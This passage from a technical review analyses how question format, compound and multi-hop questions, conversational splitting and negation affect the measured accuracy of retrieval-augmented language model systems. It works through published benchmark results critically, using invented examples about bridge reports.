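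These paired results also allow a better test of the guessing formula, which for five options becomes $k=(5A-1)/4$. On the maths problems with a listed number as the answer, the formula gives 79.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 59.2 per cent for Gemma, very close to their short-answer scores of 79.6 and 58.7 per cent. But options can also lower a score. On the deduction problems, the formula gives 23 per cent for GPT-3.5, which got 53 per cent right as short answers. Song and colleagues read the model's reasoning on those multiple-choice questions and found it correct 61 per cent of the time, but the model chose the right option only 38 per cent of the time.

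Adding options can also lower scores by more than the loss of lucky guesses would explain. Going from five options to eleven reduces the chance that a blind guess is right from 20 to 9 per cent. That should have lowered Gemma's score on the maths problems by about 4.5 points, but it fell by 21.7. GPT-4o and the two Llama models showed no significant change on those problems.

### When none of the options is right

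The lowest scores in the table are for problems whose answer was missing from the list. The models often calculated a number that wasn't among the options and chose the nearest one. Small changes in wording also affected scores. GPT-3.5's rose from 16.7 to 32.3 per cent when the last option was "None of the above" instead of "Something else". GPT-4o did better on these problems than on short-answer questions, partly because a wrong calculation could also lead it to "Something else", the correct option.

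Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, ran a larger test with 28 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When they replaced the correct option with "None of the above", scores generally fell by 30 to 50 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8 to 65.7 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1 to 60.3. When they replaced a wrong option instead, scores barely changed. The drop was smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and then check whether it is among the options.

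Some of the drop may come from the questions themselves. If "a fetus" is the right answer and a tester removes it, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to exclude questions like this, but it agreed with human annotators on only 72.4 per cent of a sample. (They also report a kappa of 0.82 for this agreement, which is impossible because kappa corrects for chance and can't exceed the raw agreement.) People also do worse when "None of the above" is correct. In an earlier study of students that Tam and colleagues cite, the average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 on such questions.

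The weakness can also hide retrieval failures. If the search misses the Marlow report and returns the Ostrey report, the text doesn't support any date for Marlow, so the system should decline to answer. A model that always picks the closest option will instead choose 9 October 1996, or guess and sometimes be right. Extra training can make a model more willing to reject every option, but less accurate when one of them is correct. When Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions of this kind, its score rose from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent when "None of the above" was right and fell from 64.1 to 54.7 per cent when it was wrong.

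### Yes/no questions in a RAG system

Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, compared yes/no and open questions in complete RAG systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote multi-hop questions from Wikipedia passages, and several RAG set-ups answered them. Half of the questions had yes/no answers.

| Question type | Correctness, yes/no | Correctness, open | Recall, yes/no | Recall, open |
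|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two things | 0.289 | 0.390 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Find what two things share | 0.383 | 0.583 | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Chain of two facts | 0.318 | 0.478 | 0.806 | 0.778 |

The searches found nearly the same share of the evidence for both forms, so retrieval can't explain the lower scores on yes/no questions. The scoring method probably explains much of the gap. Brehme and Jatowt used the answer correctness score from RAGAS, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. By default, three quarters of this score depends on how well the statements in the answer match those in the reference, and the rest depends on how similar the two texts' embeddings are.

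Suppose the question is "Did the Marlow Bridge open before the Ostrey Bridge?" and the reference answer is "No". A system might reply, "No. The Marlow Bridge opened in 1998 and the Ostrey Bridge in 1996." Only one of the reply's three statements is in the reference, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and the F1 for this part is 0.5, although the reply is correct and helpful. The reply also has little similarity to a bare "No". Replies to open questions with short references lose marks for extra statements too, but a bridge's name resembles a sentence that contains it.

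The scores also suggest that the metric explains the low results. If answers were marked simply right or wrong, random guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, yet all three scores are below 0.4. The systems had most of the evidence, so they are unlikely to have done worse than chance, though frequent refusals could also lower the scores. Counting the replies that gave the right "yes" or "no" would show whether the metric is the cause. Until someone does this, the study is weak evidence that yes/no questions are harder, as is the tentative result in LiveRAG.

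### Small gains from retrieval in medicine

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on open-ended and multiple-choice medical questions. The study combined five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with four retrieval methods and four collections, from research abstracts to online health forums.

On seven sets of open questions, retrieval raised the average ROUGE-L score by at most 1.18 points out of 100. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the reference. On three sets of exam questions, retrieval often lowered accuracy. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 75.7 per cent to between 68.6 and 72.3, depending on the retrieval collection. Of the 20 combinations of model and collection, only two beat the same model without retrieval, and by half a point or less.

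These results are less conclusive for the open questions. Average ROUGE-L scores were only about 13 or 14, because a correct answer in different words shares few word sequences with the reference. A real improvement in accuracy could easily fail to raise the score. The exam results depend heavily on the test set-up. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.8 per cent on MedQA without retrieval in this study and 69.0 per cent in Chang and colleagues' study, a gap larger than any effect of retrieval on MedQA in either study.

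Nourbakhsh and colleagues also chose 100 research questions answerable by yes, no or maybe, for which a language model had judged all the retrieved texts sufficient. Without retrieval, the models got 38 to 46 per cent right. With the texts BM25 found, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 41 to 66 per cent, but Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 38 to 35. Adding 20 unrelated documents reduced every model to between 23 and 35 per cent, about what guessing among three answers would give. The questions come from PubMedQA, where a little over half of the answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" might have beaten most of these scores.

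Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is how models use evidence. Their results support this for questions that models can often answer from memory, but *AfriEconQA*'s factoid questions show how much retrieval can help when models can't.

### Multiple choice as a stand-in for open questions

Testers like multiple choice because a simple program can mark it, without an LLM judge or a panel of doctors. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it gives similar results to open questions. The models received complete hospital discharge summaries and answered questions about them, so there was no search. On a sample of 3,286 questions, 23 models answered both with five options and in free text, and GPT-5.4 marked the free-text answers. For questions about the patients' care, the correlation between the two formats was 0.948 for the models' scores and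 0.879 for their rankings.

The models' accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions about patients' care ranged from 43 to 98 per cent. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, because almost any reasonable test would separate the weakest models from the strongest. A correlation also ignores the level of the scores. In Song and colleagues' maths problems, the short-answer version and the five-option version with the answer listed ranked the five models in the same order, although Llama 3.2 1B scored 48.0 per cent on one and 10.7 per cent on the other.

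Two formats can rank models the same way and still disagree on individual questions. If three models scored 60, 70 and 80 per cent in both formats, the correlation would be exactly 1, yet each model could still answer many questions correctly in one format and wrongly in the other. A system that picks the right date from four options may not give that date without the options, which matters to someone who needs a particular answer from the ministry's folder.

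Balepur and colleagues argue against using multiple choice as the standard format. They regard choosing an answer and producing one as separate skills, citing studies in which models were inconsistent between the two. They also estimate that only about 7 per cent of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to judge or compare answers. They would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension tests and for tasks that involve comparing answers, such as reranking.

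For other purposes, they suggest removing the options and checking the short answer against the reference, or keeping the options and also marking the model's explanation. Removing the options works for "When did the Marlow Bridge open?" but not for "Which of these bridges opened first?", which makes no sense without the list.

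## Several questions asked as one

The five systems tested in RAGProbe failed most often on compound questions. They failed on 78 per cent of those drawn from one document and 91 per cent of those drawn from several. Other question forms also need more than one piece of evidence, but they make different demands on a system.

| Form | Question | Work for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | When did the Marlow Bridge open, and what did the Ostrey Bridge cost? | Two searches in any order, two answers |
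| Comparison | Which cost more, the Marlow Bridge or the Ostrey Bridge? | Two searches in any order, one answer |
| Multi-hop | What else did the engineer of the Marlow Bridge design? | Find the engineer's name, then search for it |
| List | Which bridges did the ministry open in the 1990s? | Find an unknown number of passages |

Each part of a compound question makes sense alone, so a system can search for all the parts at once. It can't do that with the multi-hop question, because the second search needs a name that only the first can supply. A system can count the parts of a compound question in the prompt, but a list question doesn't reveal how many items the answer has, so it is easy to stop early, as the models in *AfriEconQA* did. A question that sets several conditions on one bridge differs from all of these because a single passage may satisfy every condition.

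### Where a joined question goes wrong

In a simplified model, using one embedding for a joined question lowers its similarity to each part in a dense retriever. Suppose the question about Marlow and the question about Ostrey have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the embedding of the joined question lies midway between them. Its cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) with each part is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. With $m$ parts at right angles to one another, it is $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about 0.58 for three.

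A chunk that is vaguely about both parts can score higher than a chunk that answers one. Suppose the introduction to an annual report mentions both bridges but gives no dates or costs, and has a similarity of 0.6 with each part. Its similarity with the joined question is (0.6 + 0.6)/√2, or 0.85, so it ranks above the two chunks that hold the answers. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ammann, Golde and Akbik, 2025) gives a realistic example, in which a search for which of NVIDIA, Apple and Google made the biggest profit in 2023 might return a market overview that names all three companies but omits their earnings. The loss for the ministry's folder would probably be smaller, because real embeddings are not exact averages and the embeddings of two questions about bridges are not at right angles.

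The parts also share the limited space in the prompt. If a separate search for each part returns the right chunk somewhere in its first three results, a three-part question needs room for nine chunks to be sure of including all the evidence. A system that passes on only five chunks will often leave a part without evidence.

The generator may drop one part of a compound question or merge two parts, for example by giving the Ostrey cost as the cost of the Marlow Bridge. A reader will notice a missing answer more easily than a merged one.

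### How much strict marking explains

Sivasothy and colleagues counted a reply to a compound question as complete only if it answered every part. With independent errors, a system that gets each part right with probability $p$ gets all $n$ right with probability $p^n$. For three parts and $p=0.60$, the possible results are:

| Parts answered correctly | Share of prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 |
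| 2 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 28.8 |
| 0 | 6.4 |

If a system answers each part of a three-part question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get at least one part right in 94 per cent of prompts but will fail 78 per cent if all three parts must be right. The predicted 78 per cent equals the five systems' actual failure rate on compound questions from one document. The 60 per cent figure was their average success rate on date questions.

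This match is weaker for individual systems. The table below estimates $1-p$ from each system's failure rates on single number and date questions. These estimates are rough because the parts of a compound prompt could ask for any kind of information. All figures are percentages.

| System | Predicted failure rate | Observed, one document | Observed, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quivr | 42–49 | 100 | 100 |
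| Danswer | 66–82 | 70 | 70 |
| Ragflow | 82–88 | 80 | 97 |
| Verba | 66–82 | 40 | 90 |
| Rag-stack | 98–99 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 72–78 | 78 | 91 |

Quivr failed about twice as often as predicted, so strict marking can't explain its results. Verba did much better than predicted on questions whose parts came from one document. It failed on 40 per cent of them, close to its failure rates of 30 and 43 per cent on single questions. This would happen if the three parts usually succeeded or failed together, perhaps because a search that found the right document tended to find all three chunks. Verba failed on 90 per cent of questions whose parts came from different documents, more than predicted.

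On average, strict marking can account for nearly all of the 78 per cent, and for all but 13 to 19 percentage points of the 91 per cent. Faulty questions, such as the one about an unnamed album, probably explain some of the rest. Sivasothy and colleagues did not mark the parts separately, so we can't tell from their data how often joining the questions made a system get a part wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

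### Searching for several things with one vector

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, tested how well one vector can find several different targets. They used ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and questions that ask for lists from QAMPARI, all with more than one right answer. All four dense retrievers they tested were less likely to find the full set of answers when the embeddings of a question's gold passages were farther apart. The pattern also held among questions with similar numbers of answers.

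AMER is a retriever that produces several query vectors for each question. A language model reads the question and outputs a vector, then takes that vector as further input and outputs the next, for a fixed number of steps. AMER runs a separate search with each vector and fills the final list by taking one result from each search in turn.

The first test of AMER used artificial data with no text. Each input vector had five target vectors, placed far apart in a collection of 200,000. AMER found all five targets every time, while a single-vector retriever did so at most 21 per cent of the time. In one version of the data, where some targets were exact opposites of others, the single-vector retriever never found all five, because moving a query closer to one of two opposites moves it away from the other.

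The gain over a single-vector retriever was much smaller on real questions, at 4 per cent for AmbigQA and 21 per cent for QAMPARI. The gains rose to 5 and 144 per cent on the questions whose gold passages were furthest apart. Chen and colleagues found that passages answering the same real question tend to be alike, so one vector can often retrieve them all. Neither dataset contains compound questions. A prompt about an Olympic town, an album and baseball probably needs passages that are further apart than those for a typical list question, so such prompts might gain more from several vectors.

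### Questions with several intents

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MuISQA*, tested complete systems on 500 scientific questions that ask for a list and several facts about each item. One asks which drugs can treat Alzheimer's disease, and what their active molecules and side effects are. The collection holds 20 research articles for each question. DeepSeek-V3 drafted the reference answers from these articles, and five people corrected the drafts.

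The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-72B as the language model, in per cent. All the systems retrieved ten passages.

| System | Reference facts in the retrieved passages | Given answers that were correct | Reference answers that the system gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 61.2 | 56.7 | 46.6 |
| Query rewriting | 63.1 | 54.8 | 47.2 |
| HyDE (search with one invented answer) | 63.5 | 56.5 | 46.7 |
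| Search with sub-questions | 62.9 | 54.8 | 45.6 |
| One search per invented fact | 67.5 | 57.8 | 49.1 |

The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, in which a language model writes a plausible answer and splits it into single statements, such as one about a drug's side effects. The system searches for each statement separately and merges the results by reciprocal rank fusion. With four language models, the method found 4 to 6 points more of the reference facts than plain RAG and covered 2 to 4 points more of the reference answers.

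Plain RAG retrieved 61 per cent of the facts but gave only 47 per cent of the answers, so the generator probably left out some of the retrieved facts. Splitting the search can't prevent those omissions.

The reference answers in *MuISQA* are incomplete. One question asks which countries the Mekong flows through, and its reference answer lists China, Myanmar and Viet Nam but not Laos, Thailand or Cambodia. A system that named all six would have half its answers marked wrong. *MuISQA* also does not ask each request as a separate question, so its results show that compound questions are hard but not how much of the difficulty comes from combining the requests.

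### Answering several questions in one reply

Giving a model several problems in one prompt, without search, shows how many of the failures come from the generator alone. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, gave seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, batches of up to 100 short classification problems, such as whether a review is positive. Average accuracy was 75.5 per cent when the models got one problem at a time and 72.3 per cent when they got a batch. Errors were spread fairly evenly through the batch. If a question needed three correct answers and errors were independent, the success rate would fall from 43 to 38 per cent.

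Batches of problems from a single test set caused little or no loss of accuracy, but mixing problems from different test sets caused a net loss of about 10 points per problem. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B were given two to ten reasoning problems at a time. Accuracy was lower than for the same kind of problem asked alone in 82 per cent of comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points, and higher in the other 18 per cent, by an average of 2.9 points.

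RAGProbe's cross-document prompts were mixed in a similar way, and three of its five systems used a version of GPT-3.5. Lowering $p$ by 10 points for each part, from 0.60 to 0.50, would raise the predicted failure rate from 78 to 88 per cent, close to the observed 91. So the models may have failed on parts of those prompts even when the search succeeded, though the reasoning problems were a different kind of task from RAGProbe's.

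The form of the request also affected accuracy. When Wang and colleagues gave the models the same problems but asked them to list the numbers of all the texts with a given label, instead of labelling each text, accuracy fell by an average of 32 points. The models could pick out the right numbers when the labels were already printed, so the difficulty was in labelling and selecting together. "Which of these bridges opened before 1997?" is this kind of request, and a system might answer it better by first writing down each bridge's date and then choosing.

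Newer models can handle long batches, but they fail more often as the batch grows. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used only items that every model got right when given them one at a time, then asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews, over batches of 2 to 2,000 items. The success rate declined slightly up to about 100 items, fell noticeably above 200, and was below 20 per cent at 2,000.

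Some decline is inevitable when every item has to be right. A model that judges 99.92 per cent of items correctly would get all of 2,000 right only 20 per cent of the time. But the models made more errors than a constant rate this low would produce. In a version of the test that asked for every judgement as well as the total, runs with at least one wrong judgement had an average of 5.5 to 117, depending on the model. A constant error rate of 0.08 per cent would produce only one or two, even in a run of 2,000 items.

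The number of items affected success more than the length of the text did. The correlation with success was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for length, and length had no significant effect when the number of items was fixed. Adding filler that more than doubled the average item length also made little difference, but the filler repeated a few sentences about grass and sky and would be easier to ignore than retrieved chunks about the wrong bridge.

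The models omitted items outright in only 171 of 4,620 runs, almost always with 500 items or more. They suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those 171 runs. A current model is therefore unlikely to skip one of three clearly separated questions, although this test used items of a single kind rather than unrelated requests.

### Splitting the question before the search

If one search can't serve several parts, a system can run one search for each. Ammann and colleagues' version of decomposition has five steps:

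1. A language model splits the question into at most five sub-questions. For the compound question about the bridges, these should include "When did the Marlow Bridge open?" and "What did the Ostrey Bridge cost?"
2. A dense retriever searches for the original question and for each sub-question.
3. The system merges the results and removes duplicates.
4. A reranker scores every remaining chunk against the original question and keeps the best ten.
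5. The generator answers the original question from those ten chunks.

They tested it on MultiHop-RAG, whose questions need evidence from several news articles, with Qwen2.5-32B as the language model. The table shows the share of questions with at least one gold passage among the first results, and the search time per question.

| System | First 4 results (%) | First 10 results (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
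| One dense search | 61.1 | 78.1 | 0.03 |
| With decomposition | 65.5 | 81.0 | 16.7 |
| With a reranker | 68.7 | 78.1 | 0.88 |
| With both | 76.3 | 87.2 | 18.9 |

Decomposition and reranking worked better together than either did alone. Decomposition retrieves more of the right passages but also more irrelevant ones, and the reranker filters the larger pool. The retrieval measure suits compound questions poorly, because a system that finds evidence for only one part still counts as a success. Answers improved less than retrieval did. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 25.4 to 28.1 per cent.

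Writing sub-questions took almost all the extra time. The language model wrote exactly five for 93 per cent of MultiHop-RAG questions and 99 per cent of HotpotQA questions, although two thirds of the HotpotQA questions need only two pieces of evidence. The limit of five evidently acted as a target. A compound question already states its parts, so prompting for one sub-question per part should avoid most of the wasted searches.

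Reranking can also bring back the original problem, because it scores each chunk against the whole question, and a chunk about the Ostrey cost answers only half of it. If the Marlow chunks score slightly higher, they may take all ten places. Taking the best chunk for each sub-question in turn, as AMER does with its query vectors, would guarantee each sub-question some of those places.

### Splitting multi-hop questions

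Writing all the sub-questions at the start doesn't work well for multi-hop questions. To find out what else the engineer of the Marlow Bridge designed, a system must first find the engineer's name. Ammann and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline never updates its sub-questions based on what it finds. An agent that searches in sequence can do this, but an error in the first answer carries over into the second search.

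Li and colleagues' method avoids the sequence by guessing the facts it needs to find. To check whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, it searches for "Scott Derrickson is an American filmmaker" and a similar sentence about Wood. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, it found 89.8 per cent of the evidence in the first ten results, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best of six other systems. Even a wrong guess can help. A false statement about Francis Bacon's father raised the similarity to the right passage from 0.382 to 0.645, presumably because it used the right names and vocabulary. The method is less useful for a private folder, because the model has no information about facts such as who designed the Marlow Bridge.

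*Transforming Questions and Documents for Semantically Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, 2025) describes a system that changes the documents as well as the question. For each chunk, Qwen3-8B writes in advance about ten questions that the chunk can answer, and the system indexes their embeddings. The Marlow chunk might produce "When did the Marlow Bridge open?", which is nearly identical to the sub-question that a compound prompt would yield. The system then compares incoming questions with the indexed ones, retrieves the chunks that the best matches came from and reranks them.

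With GPT-4o as the generator, the system averaged an F1 of 63.9 on three multi-hop datasets, compared with 57.0 for MacRAG, a strong earlier system. The gain was about 10 points on two of the datasets but only 0.4 on HotpotQA. Each chunk must still make sense alone, because a model given just the sentence "It cost 42.5 million euros" could write only the question "What did it cost?"

### What splitting costs with a newer model

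*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) tested decomposition with Claude Opus 4.7 on 13 questions about 24 research papers. The preregistered main study compared ordinary RAG with a wiki that the model had compiled from the papers and browsed to answer each question. Two LLM judges scored how well the answers connected findings from different papers. On the four questions designed to test this, RAG averaged 3.25 out of 10 and the wiki averaged 9.88.

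In an exploratory follow-up, the model split each question into two to five sub-questions, ran the RAG pipeline on each and wrote a final answer from the chunks cited in the partial answers. This raised RAG's score to 9.50 and closed about 94 per cent of the gap.

| | Ordinary RAG | RAG with decomposition | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for connecting papers (4 questions) | 3.25 | 9.50 | 9.88 |
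| Tokens for all 13 questions | 78,000 | 491,000 | 1,651,000 |
| Minutes for all 13 questions | 3.3 | 26.8 | 22.0 |
| Average length of an answer in words | 385 | 604 | 740 |
| Cited claims that the cited text supports (%) | 53.8 | 32.4 | 41.5 |

Decomposition used 6.3 times as many tokens as ordinary RAG. It also took eight times as long, mainly because the pipeline handled the sub-questions one after another. Running them in parallel would save time but not tokens.

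The answers with decomposition also had the weakest citations. Cochran had predicted better citation support on multi-hop questions, but it fell from 76.0 to 39.1 per cent. These figures come from a corrected analysis, because the first version cut most of RAG's cited passages short before scoring them. Even the corrected scorer, GPT-5.4, agreed with two human annotators on only 69 and 65 of 100 claims, below Cochran's minimum of 70 per cent, and the annotators did not check any claims from the decomposition system. The low support figure is therefore tentative.

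The gain in connecting papers is also uncertain, because it is based on four questions and longer answers have more room to link papers. The three systems rank in the same order by length as by score. Cochran's questions require a synthesis of several papers, so results on them are weak evidence about simple compound questions, whose parts each have a short answer that a tester can check directly.

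### One question spread over several turns

People also spread a single question over several messages. Someone might write "I'm trying to find out what a bridge cost", then "it's one of the ministry's", then "it opened in May 1998". The first message could match any bridge report. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, simulated such conversations with 750 multi-hop questions, ten models and seven retrieval methods. They used GPT-4o-mini to split each question into clues and reviewed every set by hand.

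They compared three versions of each question: the original, all the clues together in one message, and one clue per turn. The drop in score from the original to the single message measures the effect of rewording, and any further drop measures the effect of spreading the clues over turns. For the results in the table, the system searched with all the user's messages so far. The figures are average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a negative loss means the score rose.

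| Retrieval method | Original question | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading over turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense retrieval | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| RAPTOR | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
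| No retrieval | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Across the seven retrieval methods, F1 fell by an average of 5.1 points, or 11.7 per cent. Rewording the questions lowered F1 by 5.8 points, and spreading the clues over several turns recovered 0.6 points. HippoRAG, ToG-2 and LightRAG lost least from rewording. All three use a language model to extract names or keywords from the question before searching, which removes phrases such as "I'm trying to find out".

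The scoring favours conversations, however, because Handa and Azad kept the best answer from each one. A system that answered after every clue had several chances, while a system given the whole question had one. Spreading a question over turns therefore probably hurts performance more than the table suggests. In a separate comparison of cases where both versions had retrieved all the evidence, the conversations scored 11.6 points lower, so the models evidently had trouble combining passages that arrived at different times.

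Conversations also made results less predictable. Handa and Azad ran each question five times and measured the gap between the best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles). The gap grew by 47 per cent, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while the score in the best runs fell by only 1.9 points.

A simple remedy is to repeat all the clues in one final message and search with that message. Handa and Azad tried this with three of the models, and it recovered 92 to 123 per cent of the loss for the three methods that extract names or keywords. It recovered only 7 to 39 per cent for the other methods, which still searched with the reworded clues. A system could instead rewrite the clues as one complete question before searching, although the rewrite could introduce errors.

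Splitting a compound question over several turns should be safer than splitting a multi-hop question into clues. "When did the Marlow Bridge open?" and "What did the Ostrey Bridge cost?" are both complete questions, so each gives the retriever a name to search for. The main risk is a shortened follow-up, such as "And what did the Ostrey one cost?" A system that searches with only the latest message loses the word "Bridge", and one that searches with the whole conversation brings Marlow back into the query.

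## Questions with negation, exclusion or several conditions

"Which bridges opened in 1998?" and "Which bridges did not open in 1998?" share most of their words but have no answers in common. Each part of a compound question names something to search for, but "not" only changes which passages count. The table shows four such forms, with answers for three of the ministry's bridges: Ostrey (opened in 1996), Tarrow (1997) and Marlow (1998).

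| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Which bridges did not open in 1998? | Ostrey, Tarrow |
| Exclusion | Which bridges other than Ostrey opened in the 1990s? | Tarrow, Marlow |
| Either of two conditions | Which bridges opened in 1996 or 1998? | Ostrey, Marlow |
| Several conditions at once | Which bridges opened before 1997 and cost under 40 million euros? | Ostrey |

The last question also has the difficulties of date and number conditions described earlier.

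### Why "not" hardly changes the search

Suppose an embedding were the sum of one vector per word, all of equal length and at right angles to each other. The plain question about 1998 has five words, and the negated one has the same five (counting "open" and "opened" as one word) plus "did" and "not". The cosine similarity of the two questions would then be 5/√(5 × 7), or about 0.85.

Let $\mathbf{q}$ be the embedding of the plain question, $\mathbf{e}$ the change that the negation makes to it, and $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ the embeddings of the Marlow and Ostrey reports. The Marlow report should rank higher for the first question and lower for the second:

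$$\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{o})>0,\qquad(\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{e})\cdot(\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{o})<0$$

The order reverses only if $\mathbf{e}$ favours Ostrey by more than $\mathbf{q}$ favours Marlow. In the simplified model $\mathbf{e}$ favours neither, because neither report contains "did" or "not", so the Marlow report comes first both times. BM25 has the same problem, because a match on "1998" can only raise a report's score.

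Embedding models process words in context and could learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, but many of them train on MS MARCO, which contains very few negations.

### Ranking a passage against its opposite

*NevIR* (2023) tests whether retrieval models handle negation. Each item has two passages that differ only in a negation, and one question for each passage. A model passes an item if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so random guessing would pass 25 per cent of items on average. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times and fails. In the original study, models that read the question and passage together did slightly better than chance, and all other types did worse.

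In 2025, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models.

| Model | Type | Items passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Word matching | 2.0 |
| DPR | Dense retriever | 6.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Dense retriever | 22.6 |
| GritLM-7B | Dense retriever | 39.0 |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Reranker | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | Language model as reranker | 70.1 |
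| o3-mini | Language model as reranker | 77.3 |

People pass every item. The two language models saw both passages, so their scores are also indirect evidence of whether a generator given the right passage treats a question and its opposite consistently. Even o3-mini failed more than a fifth of the items. Some of the failed items required more than understanding "not", such as deciding whether an invitation to an informal exhibition meant the event was officially organised. Newer models may do better, since o3-mini dates from early 2025.

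Ranking passages is also a different task from answering questions. A more direct test would give a model the Marlow report and ask it to mark "The Marlow Bridge opened in 1998" and "The Marlow Bridge did not open in 1998" as true or false. The tester would count how often the model gave both statements the same mark. Statements are safer than yes/no questions because "no" in reply to a negative question is ambiguous.

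Training on negated pairs raises retrievers' scores on negation. After training on *NevIR*'s examples, a dense retriever passed about half of the items, but it ranked results for ordinary web searches less well. When van den Elsen and colleagues kept the version that was best at negation, its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO (the average of one divided by the position of the first right result) was 0.06. Choosing instead the version with the best average on both tests raised this to 0.20 and lowered the *NevIR* score by about one point.

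The training also carried over poorly to other kinds of negation. *ExcluIR* (2024) has 3,452 questions that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Dense retrievers trained on either *NevIR* or *ExcluIR* did not improve on the other. Only MonoT5, a reranker, improved on both. The dense retrievers may have learned the patterns of one test without learning what negation means.

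### Combining "and", "or" and "not"

*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) tests combinations of conditions with 3,357 questions. Each joins Wikipedia categories, as in "shorebirds that are not sandpipers", and was reworded by crowdworkers. Questions with "not" or "and" were especially hard for the retrievers. For *BoolQuestions* (2024), a language model wrote questions from given paragraphs in the style of a search engine user. The model was then prompted to answer each question from the text or reply "Cannot answer".

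Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, tested newer retrievers on *QUEST* and two artificial datasets. The first, LIMIT, comes from *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. It contains lists of things that 50,000 invented people like, and questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Degenhart and colleagues built the second, LIMIT+, from the same collection by adding logical conditions to the questions, as in "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" The table gives recall@100.

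| Retriever | *QUEST* | LIMIT | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.197 | 0.964 | 0.837 |
| GritLM-7B (dense) | 0.419 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B (dense) | 0.384 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| LogiCol (dense, trained on logical questions) | 0.419 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 0.294 | 0.930 | 0.733 |

Degenhart and colleagues conclude that dense retrievers succeed on *QUEST* partly by matching topics, without enforcing the conditions. That is plausible, but LIMIT+ is weak evidence about how dense retrievers handle logic, because they had already failed on LIMIT's single conditions. The scores are more informative for BM25, which lost about 13 points when the questions became logical. (The abstract gives BM25 a recall of about 0.96 on LIMIT+, but that figure belongs to LIMIT.)

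Recall@100 also does not reflect some ranking errors. BM25 gives a higher score for a match on "Rams" even when the question excludes it, so Rams fans may rank above the right people. Recall@100 does not fall as long as the right people are somewhere in the first hundred results.

Both artificial sets suit BM25, because their questions repeat the documents' words exactly. Replacing the liked items with synonyms in a small version of LIMIT cut BM25's score by nearly 90 per cent and that of Qwen3's embedding model by 39 per cent. On the image captions in *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, a small dense model beat BM25 on 73 per cent of the queries with complex conditions and did worse on only 7 per cent. Dense models made errors there too, such as returning purple butterflies for "purple flower".

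A retrieval system can handle "but not" by subtracting word weights. The retriever SPLADE gives each text a weight for every word in a vocabulary, so a system can subtract the weights for "Los Angeles Rams" from those for "Thin Mints". On LIMIT+, this raised nDCG@20 for "A but not B" questions from 0.17 to 0.37. Adding the weights for "A and B" questions scored only 0.09, probably because a strong match on one condition can make up for missing the other.

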